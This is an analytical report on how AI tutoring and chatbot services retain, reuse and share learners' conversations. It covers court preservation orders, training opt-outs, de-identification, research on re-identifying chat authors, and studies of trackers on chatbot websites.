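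OpenAI thinks it can avoid this trade-off. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes software OpenAI has been testing that looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends the company only a narrow warning signal. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If this works as well as a stored log, companies will find it harder to justify routinely storing learners' chats on safety grounds.

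### The New York Times preservation order

A lawsuit over newspaper articles showed that a court can override a company's deletion policy. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its journalism without permission, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work, but OpenAI was deleting some of them under its normal policies.

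Magistrate Judge Ona Wang first took up the problem in January 2025, when she refused to make OpenAI preserve everything but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws gave many of them a right to it. By May it still hadn't said whether it would preserve the logs without an order. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to keep and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

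OpenAI asked for reconsideration, and Wang refused three days later. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also applied to everyone who deleted chats for other reasons, such as pupils who regretted what they had typed about their families.

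OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) states that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and customers with zero data retention were exempt. A student could therefore still delete a chat from her university's ChatGPT Edu account, but OpenAI had to keep any chats she deleted from her personal account. The order may also have covered learners who had never opened ChatGPT, if their tutoring app used an OpenAI model without zero data retention.

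OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already preserved, except for logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, but these are mostly news sites, so this will affect few learners.

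Lightcap says the remaining data is from April to September 2025. It presumably starts in April because of OpenAI's 30-day window, since a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been in its systems when Wang issued the order. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open this data, and that the company can use it only to meet its legal obligations. As of October 2025, OpenAI had not given the data to the publishers or the court.

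The publishers also asked for a sample of 20 million consumer chat logs, which Wang described in November 2025 as "retained" and anonymised. OpenAI proposed searching the sample and handing over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld Wang's rulings on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein also rejected the argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that the order was for de-identified logs. Because OpenAI couldn't limit the sample to conversations involving the publishers, the logs could still include homework and personal conversations unrelated to journalism.

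The two sides are still arguing about what OpenAI kept. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing the company of deleting logs and concealing its search tools. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives more of the allegations. The publishers say an OpenAI engineer's testimony revealed a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which OpenAI had built before the lawsuit to check for copyright infringement. They also say OpenAI redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they were unusable. If the publishers are right about the database, OpenAI had unlinked copies of a very large number of conversations, for a purpose few users would have guessed.

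Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026. The court's order gives no date on which OpenAI may delete the data it set aside. An American pupil who deleted a chat from her own account on 1 June 2025 would have expected OpenAI to erase it by 1 July, but OpenAI still has it unless a later order has allowed OpenAI to delete it.

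### One message under three sets of terms

Suppose a 19-year-old student asks for help with a chemistry problem on 1 December 2026 and deletes the message the same day, which counts as day 1. The table gives the dates by which the companies should have erased it from a consumer account, assuming no court intervenes.

| Stage | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message leaves active systems | 31 December 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 31 December 2026 |
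| Message leaves backups | No separate date | 1 August 2027 | No separate date |
| **Last copy gone, if no exception applies** | **31 December 2026** | **1 August 2027** | **31 December 2026** |
| Last copy gone, if she sent feedback | No date | 1 December 2029 | 1 December 2031 |
| Last copy gone, if a safety system flagged it | No date | 1 December 2029 if a person reviewed it; otherwise no date | 1 December 2028 for the text, 1 December 2033 for the scores |

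The later dates are approximate because Google and Anthropic don't say exactly when their longer periods begin; the table counts from day 1. Google's backup date assumes that the six months follow the two months for active systems. If they overlap, the backups should be empty by 1 June 2027. For ChatGPT and Claude, the dates assume that the 30-day promise covers backups, though neither company says so directly.

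If the student had let Anthropic train on her Claude chats, the company could keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, until 1 December 2031. Anthropic says it won't use a deleted chat to train future models, but it doesn't say whether deletion removes a copy already in its training systems.

It isn't possible to give a final date for Khanmigo, because Khan Academy sets no deadline for deletion requests or backups.

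### The case for keeping records

Deleting everything immediately would make a tutor worse. If a pupil struggled with negative numbers in October, a tutor that still has those chats in March can use them to work out why she is having trouble with algebra. OpenAI similarly warns its business customers that a short retention period limits how many past chats ChatGPT can refer to. This argument supports keeping conversations for the length of a course, and Khanmigo's 365 days is a reasonable fit, although it is about twice the 180-day limit in the teachers' union standard that Microsoft accepted. A longer period is also defensible when the learner wants her old notes and can delete them. But the argument gives a university little reason to keep a graduate's chats indefinitely, and it doesn't justify keeping a chat the learner has deleted, because she has decided she no longer needs it. Summaries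 weaken the case for keeping full transcripts, since a tutor may need only a note that a pupil confuses area with perimeter.

Teachers also have reasons to read old conversations. Khan Academy keeps chat history partly so that a teacher or parent can review it, which might help settle whether a pupil wrote her own essay. The teacher needs the record until the mark is final and any appeal is over, usually a matter of months. A school could keep the few disputed conversations longer without keeping the rest.

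The best reason to keep a conversation that a learner wants deleted is that a safety investigation may need it. A threat or a sign of abuse may come to light weeks later, and the person who made the threat shouldn't be able to erase it. But Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days for routine monitoring of its most capable models, where it considers the risks of misuse greatest, so it is hard to see why a maths tutor would need to keep unflagged conversations longer. Keeping flagged text for two years is easier to defend because investigations and appeals can be slow. Anthropic doesn't explain on its retention page why it needs the scores for seven years, and a mistaken flag from school could still be on record when a student starts her first job.

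Audits are another reason to keep some records. To find out whether a tutor gives worse explanations to pupils who write in imperfect English, auditors have to compare many real conversations, perhaps over a whole school year. McGraw Hill cites quality assurance as its reason for recording everything students type into Learning Coach, but a random sample with the names removed would answer most questions about quality. Keeping identifiable records from every student for three years seems more than this purpose requires. Khan Academy's research exception is easier to justify, because researchers may need to recheck their results after publication. But its two-year retention period starts only when a study ends, so a pupil's conversation from the first month of a five-year study could remain in the research database for seven years.

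## Reuse of conversations for training, product development and research

Secondary use is any use of a conversation beyond the tutoring the learner asked for. It ranges from training a future model on a learner's essay to counting how many pupils asked about fractions. The best-known privacy setting usually covers training, and a learner who switches it off may wrongly assume that she has refused all other secondary uses too.

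### Eight kinds of secondary use

The table gives one example of each kind. The entries for general chatbots come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's privacy pages for Gemini. Those for Dojo Tutor and Learning Coach come from ClassDojo's terms and McGraw Hill's FAQs. The research example comes from *PIIvot* (Zent, Smith and Woodhead, 2025), which describes Eedi, a British maths platform where human tutors answer pupils' messages.

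| Use | Example | What the company allows itself | Can the learner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | ChatGPT, consumer account | Yes, by default | Yes, for new chats |
| Tuning the tutor | Dojo Tutor | Only with de-identified data | A parent must consent before AI processes her personal information |
| Evaluation | Learning Coach | Yes, on all inputs and outputs | McGraw Hill mentions no way to |
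| Human review | Gemini, consumer account | Yes | Only for product improvement, not for safety |
| Training safety classifiers | Claude, consumer account | Yes, on flagged chats | No |
| Memory and personalisation | Gemini, consumer account | Yes, including sensitive details | Yes |
| Advertising | Gemini, consumer account | No, at present | She doesn't need to |
| Published research | Eedi | Yes | Eedi did not ask students separately |

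The training opt-outs have a large exception for feedback. If a ChatGPT user opts out and later gives a reply a thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may control the teenager's training setting. Temporary chats are exempt from training.

School accounts usually have the opposite default. OpenAI (2026) does not train on ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT for Teachers unless the customer agrees. Google says that chats in school Gemini accounts won't go to human reviewers or be used to improve its generative models. On a more detailed page, Google says it does no training "outside your domain without permission". A domain is the school's own group of accounts, so this wording could allow a model trained for that school. The permission would presumably come from the school rather than the pupil.

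Business contracts can contain the feedback exception too. Anthropic promises in the business version of *Is my data used for model training?* not to train on these customers' conversations by default, but it may do so when someone sends feedback. Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can switch off the rating buttons, which would be a sensible precaution for a college whose students use such a plan.

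A safety classifier is software that flags conversations that appear to break the rules. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, even if the user has opted out of other training. Anthropic has good reason not to offer an opt-out here, because people trying to misuse the model would be especially likely to opt out. But the exception also covers chats flagged by mistake.

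Personalisation is a borderline case. Remembering which topics a pupil finds hard is part of tutoring, and Khan Academy calls personalisation "inherent" in the learning experience it provides. Remembering a detail about her family is harder to justify as part of tutoring. Google warns that Gemini's Memory feature may use sensitive information from past chats, and relies on the user's consent for the feature. Users can turn it off, edit the summary of what Gemini has remembered, or delete the chat that a detail came from.

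OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, initially for logged-in adults, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. The adverts can draw on the topic of the current conversation, past chats and memory. Search Engine Land reports that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and can't see the conversations. However, OpenAI can still use a student's revision questions to choose which adverts to show her. Google promises to tell Gemini users clearly if it starts using their conversations to target adverts.

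### What "we do not train on your data" leaves open

McGraw Hill says Learning Coach does not train on what students type. The company also doesn't share their data with the model vendor for training, but it uses the conversations it records for "product improvement and model evaluations".

An evaluation measures how well a model performs without changing it. For example, a company might give two models the same thousand stored questions from pupils, compare the answers and switch to the better model. The company has then kept the pupils' words and used them to develop its product, even though the evaluation did not train either model on them. Its staff may also have read the questions to judge the answers.

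Evaluation can also change how a tutor behaves. Khan Academy's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* describes reviewing a large set of students' conversations by hand to check Khanmigo's accuracy. The reviewers found that Khanmigo did better when it had human-written steps and solutions before it calculated anything, so Khan Academy redesigned the software to supply them. This improved the tutor without adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A company that uses "train" only to mean adjusting parameters could do the same and still truthfully say that it doesn't train on conversations.

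The other words in the promise can be just as narrow. "We" may exclude the model provider, or the promise may bind only the provider and not the tutoring company. "Your data" may exclude conversations from which the company has removed the learner's name. Google is unusually direct in saying that Gemini's settings don't control the processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. A user's chats can therefore still be used for improvement after the user has turned off every setting that mentions it.

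A company may analyze an account's data even if the account is exempt from training. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, OpenAI may run business customers' data through automated classifiers, partly to understand how people use its services.

A school would learn more by asking whether the company or any of its suppliers uses pupils' conversations, in any form, for anything except replying to the pupils. The teachers' union standard that Microsoft accepted covers more of these uses than most promises do, because it restricts product development as a whole.

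### What training leaves in a model

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is. During training, software gives it a passage and checks the probability, *p*, it assigned to the actual next word. The penalty is −log *p*, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The penalty is about 6.9 if the model gave the right word a 1 in 1,000 chance, and about 0.7 if it gave it a 1 in 2 chance.

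Most conversations have only a slight effect on a model trained on them, but if thousands of pupils ask why two negative numbers multiply to make a positive one, their chats together may make the model better at explaining it. Training can also teach the model a particular passage so well that it can repeat it, which researchers call memorisation. If a learner pastes the same personal statement, with her name and address at the top, into twenty chats, she increases the risk that someone who later types the first line will get the second line back.

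In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The passages included names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document. In 2023, Carlini and another team found that memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data and the length of the prompt. They estimated that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

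These figures don't apply directly to tutoring. The models are old, and their training text came largely from the web rather than from private chats. Current models are much larger, which would increase memorisation, but companies can reduce it by removing duplicates and personal details before training. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works because they don't have the training chats.

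Memorisation may also be getting too much attention. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or cryptographic protection against leaked chats. They argue that companies' data collection and models' ability to infer personal details are more pressing. This is probably right for learners, because a stored transcript is complete and readable, while a model might reproduce a fragment if someone found the right prompt.

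A company can delete a learner's chat from its database, but it can't delete the chat from a trained model in the same way. The chat's effect is spread over billions of parameters, each of which also reflects other people's text. The only certain way to remove that effect is to retrain the model without the chat, which is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that nothing of the chat remains. Mireshghallah and Li note the same problem with Grok, xAI's chatbot, where opting out does not remove data that its models have already learned from.

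OpenAI's training opt-out covers only new conversations, so a student who opts out in her final year does not withdraw the essays she shared in her first year. A learner who wants none of her chats used for training needs to opt out before she starts.

### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous conversations

Companies often say they alter conversations before reusing them. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, but someone with further information, such as the list of codes, can still identify the person. De-identified data should not be reasonably linkable to a person. Data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

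These definitions work well for a spreadsheet, where the name has its own column, but less well for a chat. Suppose a 17-year-old asks a tutor to shorten her personal statement: "I'm Ellie Marsh. I came second in the Harrowdale junior fell race in June, and my mother runs the only bakery in the village."

| Treatment | What the company keeps | Who could identify her |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised | "I'm Learner 4821. I came second in the Harrowdale junior fell race in June, and my mother runs the only bakery in the village." | The company, or anyone who looks up the race results |
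| De-identified by removing names and places | "I'm [name]. I came second in the [place] junior fell race in June, and my mother runs the only bakery in the village." | Her classmates and neighbours, and perhaps a stranger with a search engine |
| Anonymous | "One learner asked for help shortening a personal statement." | Nobody |

A company might call the middle version de-identified because software has removed the name and the place, but it arguably fails the definition, since the race and the bakery still point to one girl. The anonymous version is safe but nearly useless for studying how the tutor helped her.

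Khan Academy uses these terms even more loosely. Its article on deletion lists pseudonymised usage information and feedback among its examples of "non-personal data elements", and Khan Academy allows itself to use this data for product development, research and marketing. The same paragraph allows it to reuse pseudonymised Khanmigo conversations.

Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is still personal data under the GDPR for a company that can match the codes to people. Khan Academy promises to keep personal data no longer than necessary and, for home users, not to let outside AI providers train on it. Both promises cover only personal data, so if a conversation stops being personal data once a code replaces the name, neither clearly applies to it. The promise to schools is wider, and there is no evidence that Khan Academy has used this gap.

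Khan Academy includes pseudonymised data in its list of non-personal data, but leaves it out when explaining its legal grounds for product development. There it says that "in most cases" it uses de-identified, anonymised or aggregate data, which implies that in some cases it uses data that still identifies people. Khan Academy could resolve the inconsistency by deleting "pseudonymized" from its list of non-personal data.

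A privacy policy published under the name of Mathos AI, a maths app, classifies pseudonymised data as non-personal and allows the company to share non-personal data with third parties for advertising. The company says it won't try to re-identify anyone except where the law permits it. That promise covers only Mathos AI, so it doesn't assure learners that the third parties won't try to re-identify them.

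### Experiments in re-identification

Recent experiments have tested three ways to identify who wrote an altered chat: matching it with the same person's other chats, searching the web for the person it describes, and guessing the writer's characteristics.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested the first in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They used two collections of real conversations, WildChat (general chats with OpenAI's models) and SWE-Chat (programmers' sessions with coding software). Others had already removed the personal details they detected in both. The researchers treated the older three-quarters of each collection as chats whose authors the company knew, and the newest quarter as anonymous. They then turned every conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for the known conversation closest to each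 anonymous one.

The method correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of the SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of the WildChat users. The researchers set it to wrongly match no more than 10% of people who had no earlier conversations in its data. In one example, it linked two conversations that a person had written five months apart, from among more than 40,000 candidates. Rewriting the text in a uniform style made almost no difference to the results, nor did using software to replace names and remove emoji and catchphrases.

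The higher figure is rough because it comes from only about 30 known users, and programmers return to the same projects repeatedly. Results for tutoring might fall between those for the two collections, since pupils also return to the same novel or type of equation. The finding matters most for companies that unlink old chats from an account and keep them. If the learner still uses the service, the company has her newer chats under her name and could use them to find the older ones. Pham and colleagues show that this is possible but do not show that any company does it.

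In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that searches the web for the people behind a text. They report that it identified users of the forum Hacker News and people Anthropic had interviewed about their work with AI. The agent was usually right when it named someone, and it did work that would take a human investigator hours.

Anthropic had published 1,250 of these interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied an attack from earlier work to all of them and found 53, about 4%, with verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a particular paper's authors. Nobody could have told the participants in advance which of them would be among the 53.

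*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes how such a search can proceed with ordinary ChatGPT logs. The agent used hints about location and employer to define a broad set of candidates, then narrowed it by role and research topic, and finally by clues about publications, until only a few people remained. Dates in the chats matched the public career history of one of them. The agent named a member of the researchers' own group, so they could confirm the answer. This was one success among at most 12 people, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

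A 13-year-old has no publications or career history, so a stranger searching the web would probably find her harder to identify than a scientist. People who know her could still recognise her.

Conversations may reveal a person's characteristics even when they don't reveal the person's name. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of guesses for a group that were right with the share of people in that group who were correctly identified; a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender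 and 0.51 for age group. Most of the evidence for country and gender was in the first 5% of a person's history.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A company that profiled learners in this way could expose personal details about some of them and misjudge others. A girl who mostly asked about programming might be shown examples and adverts chosen for a boy.

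### What reuse can do for learners

The case for reuse is that companies and researchers can't find out whether a tutor teaches well without studying what happens when pupils use it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, for example, Khan Academy ran about 20 tests, each comparing a new version of its tutor, Khanmigo, with the existing one. The tests covered more than 15 million threads, and one of the main measures was whether a pupil solved the next problem on the same skill without help.

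Giving Khanmigo a summary of the pupil's recent right and wrong answers improved that measure by 3.4%, and offering a brief review of earlier skills the pupil hadn't mastered improved it by 2.7%. Limiting the system's calculation checks to work the pupil had already done halved how often Khanmigo gave away the answer. These are modest gains on the company's own measures, though even small gains help many children over millions of sessions. Solving the next problem also doesn't mean a pupil will remember the method a month later.

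The tests also suggest that a tutor may not need much of the conversation record. Pupils did no better when Khan Academy gave Khanmigo the log of the current session. The share of conversations in which the pupil was actively reasoning rose by about 5% when it supplied the previous 24 hours of relevant chats in plain text. Khan Academy now plans to extract the useful parts instead of passing on the raw logs. These results strengthen the case for keeping summaries rather than years of transcripts.

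Khan Academy says Khanmigo complies with student privacy laws, but it does not mention consent or ethics review in its account of the tests. Few people would expect a company to ask permission before trying a faster model, but tests that change how a child is taught are closer to educational research, for which a university would normally need an ethics board's approval.

Independent researchers can also find things that a company has less reason to publicise. *One Click Away* (2026) reports on a two-year randomised trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students assigned to it gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in maths over a school year, a small effect. Chalkbeat reports that students used Khanmigo on only about a third of the days they worked in Khan Academy, and that many sent off-topic messages or tried to get the answers out of it. Researchers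 need the conversations to find evidence of that kind. The examples Chalkbeat reproduces are paraphrased, so readers can see what students were doing without seeing their exact words.

Student records can also help researchers test tutors before children use them. In *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026) trained models to imitate beginners on a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. They used 6,911 pieces of code from 445 students, together with the feedback an AI tutor gave the students. Models without this training solved too many problems too early to pass for beginners, while the trained ones failed and improved at rates much closer to those of real students. A developer could try a new tutor on such a model first and discard versions whose feedback leads to more mistakes. Niousha and colleagues refer to an ethics board and describe students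 consenting to use the AI tutor, which is different from agreeing to have a model trained to imitate their mistakes.

Zaman and Garimella's study is a better model of consent, although it concerned general ChatGPT use rather than tutoring. An ethics board approved the data collection. The researchers told participants what the study was for, obtained their explicit consent and paid them more than the local minimum wage. Participants exported their own histories from ChatGPT and donated them, so the researchers didn't need OpenAI's cooperation. A study of pupils could work the same way if the pupils and their parents agreed. However, donors can't consent for the relatives and friends they have written about.

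Eedi's dataset shows how far a company can go to protect students without asking their permission. It contains 1,971 conversations between 1,073 students and human tutors, published for non-commercial research. Zent and colleagues, who work for Eedi, first filtered out unsafe content and students in the United States. Their software then looked for names, schools and other possible personal details and replaced them with invented ones, so that a real name it had missed would be hard to tell from the fakes. The software found 98.4% of these details, and people checked all 68,717 messages for the rest. The team also removed the links between each student's sessions, which makes the matching that Pham and colleagues tested more difficult. Zent and colleagues still acknowledge a small risk that personal details remain.

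Zent and colleagues asked the 31 tutors for consent, and 25 gave it. The 1,073 children had no separate chance to refuse. For their data, the researchers relied on Eedi's terms, which permit sharing personal data for research, though the researchers write that legal permission "alone is not sufficient". The tutors were easier to ask because there were fewer of them, and each appeared in many more conversations than each child did, but the conversations showed what the children didn't understand.

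The large AI companies study learners on a much bigger scale. For an education report published in April 2025, Anthropic analysed 574,740 Claude conversations from accounts with university email addresses. Software summarised and grouped the conversations so that researchers could study patterns without reading each chat. Computer science accounted for more than a third of the conversations, though only about 5% of American degrees are in the subject. At the time, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in, but the research could include students who had never done so.

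For OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages and found that about a tenth asked for tutoring or teaching. They excluded people who had opted out of training, so opting out also kept users' messages out of the research, although few of them could have known this. They also excluded users who had given their age as under 18, and Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18. These age limits protect children, but they also mean that neither this study nor Anthropic's can show how schoolchildren use the chatbots.

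## How conversations reach other companies

A tutoring conversation can reach outsiders in three ways. The tutoring company may pass it to a subprocessor that helps run the service. Trackers, which advertising and analytics companies provide as code for websites and apps, may pick up part of it on the learner's device. Or the conversation may leak because someone breaks in or the company leaves it where strangers can read it.

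Outsiders can check trackers more easily than subprocessors. A tutoring company normally sends conversations to subprocessors from its own servers, where researchers can't watch, so the evidence consists of contracts and published lists. Trackers send data from the learner's device, and anyone who records the device's traffic can see where the data goes. Most of the research is therefore about trackers, although subprocessors probably receive far more of what learners type.

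### Subprocessors in practice

Khan Academy names its AI suppliers, but schools often have to accept less detail. Utah's standard data privacy agreement, for example, requires a software company to bind its subprocessors in writing to protect student data, and to give the school a description of the subprocessors "or types of subprocessors" with access to the data. A company could arguably comply by writing "cloud hosting" without naming anyone. *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing* (Keith, Giboney and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies try to meet this requirement by sending schools their privacy policies each year, some of which are vague.

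Companies in the same corporate group may also receive data. Mind's Eye, from the British company Smartbox, helps disabled children make pictures from words, and generates the images with another company's software, DeepAI. Smartbox's general privacy policy allows it to share children's data with group companies in the United States and the EU. *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025) reports that the policy doesn't explain why those companies need the data.

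A takeover can give student data a new owner that doesn't know what the old one promised. When Utah officials asked about the video tool Loom, its new owner, Atlassian, had no record of the school body that signed Loom's original privacy agreement, even though that body was a Loom customer. Atlassian also had a policy against signing agreements written by customers.

### Trackers, session replay and chat addresses

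Suppose the pupil with the *Of Mice and Men* essay opens a chatbot in her browser, and the page contains an advertising tracker.

1. Her browser downloads the page, which instructs it to fetch a small script, often called a tag or pixel, from the advertising company's server.

2. The browser requests the script. The request gives the advertising company her IP address and the type of browser she uses.

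3. The script looks for a cookie, a small file containing an identifying code, and creates one if it finds none.

4. The script sends the advertising company a report with the code, the time, and the address and title of the page. It may send another whenever she opens a different chat.

5. The advertising company adds the reports to whatever it already holds under the same code, perhaps from shops or games sites she has visited.

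Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the advertising company is the intended recipient. Phone apps can do much the same with built-in tracking software.

Some trackers also send a hashed email address, which is a string of characters computed from the address. The string doesn't show the address, but the same address always produces the same string, so an advertising company that receives it from two sites can recognise the same person on both.

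Page addresses and titles matter more on a chatbot than on most websites. Chatbots usually give each conversation its own address, with a long identifier at the end, and many trackers report the current address by default. If anyone with the address can open the chat, the tracking company can read it too. If the chat requires a login, the company learns only that the same browser has returned to the same conversation. Titles can reveal more. A chatbot that named a pupil's chat "Essay help and dad's drinking" could disclose her father's problem to a tracking company without sending any of her messages.

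A session replay script goes further by copying what is on the page and recording changes such as clicks and scrolling, so that the website's staff can later watch a reconstruction of the visit. Web designers use these reconstructions to find buttons that people miss. A chatbot's page contains the conversation, so the script also sends the conversation to the replay company unless the chatbot company has set the script to mask the text.

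The replay company may be under contract as the chatbot company's processor, which would legally make it a supplier even though it receives the data through a tracker.

### A test of 20 chatbots

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined what 20 popular chatbot websites sent to other companies during one short conversation each. The researchers, from the University of California, Davis, opened a new account on each site and typed "pregnancy test near me", a prompt that involves both health and location. They recorded the traffic from when the page loaded until the chatbot finished replying. They decoded it and searched for the prompt, parts of the reply, the chat's title and web address, and the test user's name and email address, including hashed versions.

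Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party, meaning a company with a different owner. Together they contacted 47 such companies. The table sorts the chatbots by the most revealing part of the conversation that the researchers found reaching a third party.

| What reached a third party | Chatbots | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and parts of the reply | ChatOn, Genspark, SeaArt | Session replay by Microsoft Clarity |
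| The prompt | Kimi | Page title, sent to Google's advertising services |
| A word from the prompt | Claude, Manus | Page title, sent to Intercom, a customer-support service |
| The chat's address or identifier, but no text | ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Copilot, PolyBuzz, Qwen, Poe | Mostly advertising and analytics trackers |
| Other information only | Perplexity, OpenRouter, Mistral | Various |
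| Nothing | Gemini, Meta AI, Duck.ai | None |

Six chatbots shared at least one word of the prompt with a third party if page titles are included. The paper's headline figure of three counts only chatbots that shared readable conversation text through session replay. Genspark also sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to display a map.

On the three chatbots with unmasked replay, Clarity received the user's question and part of the answer, along with the user's name and email address, because these appeared on the page. Microsoft's own Copilot also uses Clarity, but the researchers found only message identifiers in that traffic, so a company can run session replay without sending readable text.

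Jazlan and colleagues count 15 chatbots that sent a chat's address or identifier to outside advertising, analytics or social media companies. Their results table includes Gemini among the 15, but they say elsewhere that it contacted no third party, so the correct number is probably 14. SeaArt sent chat identifiers to 12 destinations, including Facebook, TikTok and Yandex.

Gemini sent the chat's title to Google Analytics, which doesn't count as a third party because Google owns both. This partly explains Gemini's clean result. Duck.ai has a better claim to be private because it removes users' IP addresses before passing their questions to model providers.

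Several chatbots also sent account details. On Claude and Mistral, the Intercom support widget sent the user's name and email address as soon as the page loaded. Intercom also received the title of the Claude chat, which contained a word from the prompt, so it could have linked a named person to a question about pregnancy. Character.AI sent the user's email address to two services that help it find errors and test new features. SeaArt sent TikTok a hashed email address.

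### Private modes and privacy policies

Seven of the chatbots offered a private or temporary mode, and Jazlan and colleagues repeated the test in each. Five of the seven still contacted third parties, but only three outside companies received any traffic, and the researchers found no conversation content or account details in it. A learner who uses one of these chatbots for something personal would be sensible to switch the mode on. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, though, because the researchers began recording private sessions only when the private chat started. They recorded normal sessions from the first page load, which is when Intercom's widget sent names and email addresses. None of the three chatbots that sent readable text to Clarity had a private mode.

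The chatbots' privacy policies described this traffic poorly. All 20 mentioned purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight named none of the third parties that the researchers observed. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Clarity, which had received the conversation itself. Readers would reasonably assume that a list of names is complete, so a partial list can mislead them more than no list. Claude and OpenRouter did better, listing many of the third parties on their sites and the kinds of data each received.

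The study covers general chatbots, not dedicated tutors, and one prompt can't show what a month of homework would expose. The researchers used Chrome, which lacks the tracking protection built into Safari and Firefox, so learners with those browsers may be better protected. They didn't test phone apps and couldn't see what the chatbot companies' servers passed on later. Their results are good evidence of what these websites sent, but much weaker evidence that a website sends nothing if the researchers detected nothing.

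Most of these exposures would be easy to fix. Companies can mask text in session replays or turn replay off on chat pages, give chats neutral titles, and remove identifiers from the page addresses that trackers report.

### Five AI tools in British education

Atabey and colleagues studied AI tools that pupils and teachers in the UK use. They tested the products while posing as children, read the companies' policies and marketing, and consulted teachers, privacy engineers and young people. To identify trackers, they relied mainly on the browser tool Ghostery. They ran the tests between December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated them in August 2025. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, funded the work.

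| Tool | Tracking or sharing found | What the company had said |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | Trackers from Google, LinkedIn, Facebook and Microsoft in an education account | It would not use education accounts' student data commercially |
| MagicSchool AI | Amazon, Intercom and Google Ads in a 12-year-old's account, with advertising cookies on by default | It was the "most privacy-focused AI platform" |
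| Microsoft Copilot | Advertising trackers, including Google Ads | The product was for adults, until Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would admit users from 13 |
| Character.AI | Commercial tracking, with no setting to refuse it | Its privacy policy described less tracking |
| Mind's Eye | Ghostery could not test it, because it runs only as an app | Smartbox may share data within its corporate group |

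The Grammarly finding is the most serious of these because the trackers appeared even though the researchers had refused optional cookies. Neither the case studies nor the LSE press release that announced them, *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), includes replies from the five companies, which might have disputed some findings or explained them as mistakes. The Character.AI findings have independent support, since Jazlan and colleagues later found the company sending an advertising cookie to Facebook.

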